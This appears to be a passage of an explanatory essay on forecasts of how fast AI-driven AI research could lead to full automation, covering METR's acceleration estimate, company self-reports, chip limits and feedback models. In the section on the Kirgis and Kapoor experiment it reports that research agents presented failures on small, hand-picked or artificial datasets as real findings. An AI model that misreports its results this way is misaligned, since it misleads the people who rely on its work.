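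Lifland and colleagues convert METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall AI progress due to AI. Work on algorithms would have to speed up by more than that, because part of AI progress comes from adding chips, which AI researchers hardly affect. If chips and better algorithms normally contribute half each, work on algorithms must go 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7.

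They then kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that match this result, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. But even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November, so this filtering selects the model's most extreme futures. Those futures are a poor guide if the mismatch comes from an error in METR's estimate or something missing from the model. The group also made simpler extrapolations, most of which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These agree fairly well, but several start from the same few measurements, and most of the data come from one company. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and could not confidently explain why their model had been wrong.

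### Which reports come from the companies themselves

METR's estimate is the closest thing to an outside check, because most other figures come from companies that sell AI or from their staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the answers came from informal polls and an individual's speed is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

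Self-reports can also understate acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's August public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Even if the polls were accurate, they would not support a short gap, because a given acceleration is more promising when it took less extra labour to produce. Suppose that progress in algorithms rises with the amount of research labour to some fixed power. If labour has gone up 12-fold and progress 2.4-fold, the power is about 0.35, and a hundred times the original labour would make progress only about 5 times as fast. If the same 2.4-fold rise took only 3 times the labour, the power is about 0.8, and a hundredfold increase would make progress nearly 40 times as fast.

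According to Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning that it did most of the work while people supervised. No measured part of the work was fully autonomous. The index is more systematic than a staff poll, but the company still decides what to count.

The index rose so quickly that any extrapolation gives early dates. An S-shaped curve through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 90% around the end of January 2027 and 99% about four months later. Two data points aren't enough to tell whether the index will keep following that curve. Also, a company in which Claude led 99% of the work might still depend on people for the decisions in the last 1%. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the same index and got late 2027 for the arrival of their superhuman AI researcher.

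OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long, so a success rate that includes those tasks is weak evidence of what the agents could finish alone. The company aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, which would be about a year and a half after the intern.

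Both companies say AI still speeds up research mostly as an assistant. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself. But METR did see signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

### Engineering without judgment

An experiment in the summer of 2026 suggests what AI agents still lacked as researchers. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each question went to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a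 conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the researchers' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the failures as real findings. In both cases they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats when they should have changed the design. They stopped early with more than half the model budget unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain the result.

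A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ran on OpenAI's own agent software and made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. This makes it less likely that the first agent's software caused them.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to spread slowly, co-wrote the study, and the result suits their view. But the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted the papers either, in dozens of rounds of review. Both AI models are also older than those behind METR's November estimate, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with newer models.

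Other AI-written papers have done better. One passed the acceptance threshold at a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. A company reported that ACL, a major language-research conference, had accepted another, for which people prepared the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues object that such successes prove little, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Conference review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated.

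There is also evidence that judgment is improving. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. These results are compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw, because P-Zero's tests used tasks with checkable answers, while those failures came largely from deciding what would count as an answer.

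The length of the gap depends partly on how much human judgment AI research needs. If people need to supply judgment only once a week, a research team with AI can still work many times faster than one without. If judgment takes up a fifth of researchers' time and AI can't help with it, research can go at most five times faster, however good AI is at engineering.

### Whether enough chips are available for the experiments

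AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. A new training method may work in a small model and fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it at a realistic size. If a company gets ten times as many ideas but no more chips, it can't test ten times as many of them. It can only choose better ideas, run experiments with fewer bugs, or find tests that use less computing power.

If a chip shortage limits research in the earlier calculation to three times its speed without AI, the crossing takes 5.6 years instead of 4.8. With a limit of two times, it takes 6.7 years. These delays are modest because most of the time passes before AI does enough of the research to reach the limit. But if the last few tasks need another factor of 10,000 in effective compute, the limit of three adds four more years, and the limit of two adds six. A chip shortage and a long tail of hard tasks together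 therefore lengthen the gap far more than the shortage alone.

A company also has to train a new model to benefit from most discoveries. Lifland and colleagues added this step to their forecasting model in August, which slowed the later stages. METR, by contrast, saw no evidence that algorithms, chips or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

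### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement to speed up the next by enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let r be the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. Doubling efficiency allows the same chips to run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of total research then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

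Davidson estimates that r = 1.25, which would mean each doubling takes 16% less time than the last and progress keeps accelerating. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take 15% more time than the last, and progress would slow unless more chips arrived. Davidson bases his estimate on what he calls "shaky" data about past research spending, and the estimate falls if the AI researchers have to share a fixed number of chips for experiments. If doubling their number multiplies useful research by only 1.5, r is effectively about 0.73, and the feedback no longer sustains itself.

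METR published a note on this question by Parker Whitfill and the economist Tom Cunningham in July. In September Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger. METR's November result doesn't contradict them. The pace of progress could double because AI assistants had become twice as useful and then stay at that level, so one doubling doesn't show whether another will follow. But METR thought that automating more research tasks might speed up progress further, and several forecasters who had expected little acceleration this year were wrong. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to thezvi.

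The gap could be short even if the feedback never sustains itself. If AI only doubles the pace of research, Davidson's 12 years become 6. Going from TED-AI to superintelligence within months on today's chips requires self-sustaining feedback, but shortening a gap from decades to years depends on it much less.

### Erdil's case for broad automation first

Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, doubts that better research inside AI companies would quickly lead to AI that can do every job. He argues that broad automation needs data and investment from across the economy. AI research is narrow work done mostly on computers, and companies already record its code and measurements. Nobody has recorded most of what nurses, site managers and salespeople do in the same detail, so AI would have to learn it in real workplaces. Building enough chips to train and run such systems would also take far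 more money than research alone can justify.

On this view, AI spreads through the economy and improves at the same time. Firms adopt it for a few tasks, their use produces data and revenue, and AI companies spend the revenue on developing better systems. Each cycle takes time that faster research can't remove. Suppose the last stretch to full automation needs a hundredfold increase in chips, however much AI researchers improve the algorithms. If the supply triples every year, the increase takes a little over four years.

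The obvious reply is that people learn jobs from far less data than current models need. A trainee nurse becomes competent within a few years without reading the records of every hospital in the country, so a much more efficient way to learn must exist. AI that does AI research might find it through laboratory work alone. If it did, new systems could learn most jobs after a short time in a workplace, and only one or two of Erdil's rounds of data and investment would be needed.

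So the disagreement is largely about whether clever researchers can discover such a learning method with the chips they have, which nobody knows. The modest progress on continual learning so far came from ordinary experiments, which is some reason to think more research would help. But evolution needed an enormous number of lifetimes to produce the human brain, and researchers may need a great many experiments to match it. The reply is also weaker for robots, which still have to be physically tested and manufactured after the learning problem is solved.

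### What researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described much the same path from programming assistant to autonomous AI developer. They disagreed about what would happen after that and when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

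The company researchers may know more, since they see unreleased models, or they may have joined those companies because they already expected fast progress. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and ten of the 25 came through personal connections or recommendations from other participants, so their views may not be typical of the field. All of them spoke before the acceleration that METR measured. Their agreement is still informative, because both sceptics and enthusiasts expected a period in which AI does much of the research and people direct it.

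Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use. The usual reasons were staying ahead of competitors and a shortage of chips. If companies do this, the public would first see strong machine intelligence some time after it existed, so the gap between it and full automation of cognitive work would look shorter than it was. Keeping the models private would also cut off the data and revenue that Erdil thinks broad automation needs.

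### A gap that people choose to lengthen

All the November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to improve AI more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express.

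A slowdown lengthens the gap only if it comes after AI can do most research but before AI can do it without people. If companies paused earlier, before they reached strong machine intelligence, both thresholds would be delayed by about the same amount. Lifland and colleagues argue for slowing down before companies reach a superhuman AI researcher, because they think the companies aren't on track to make one safe.
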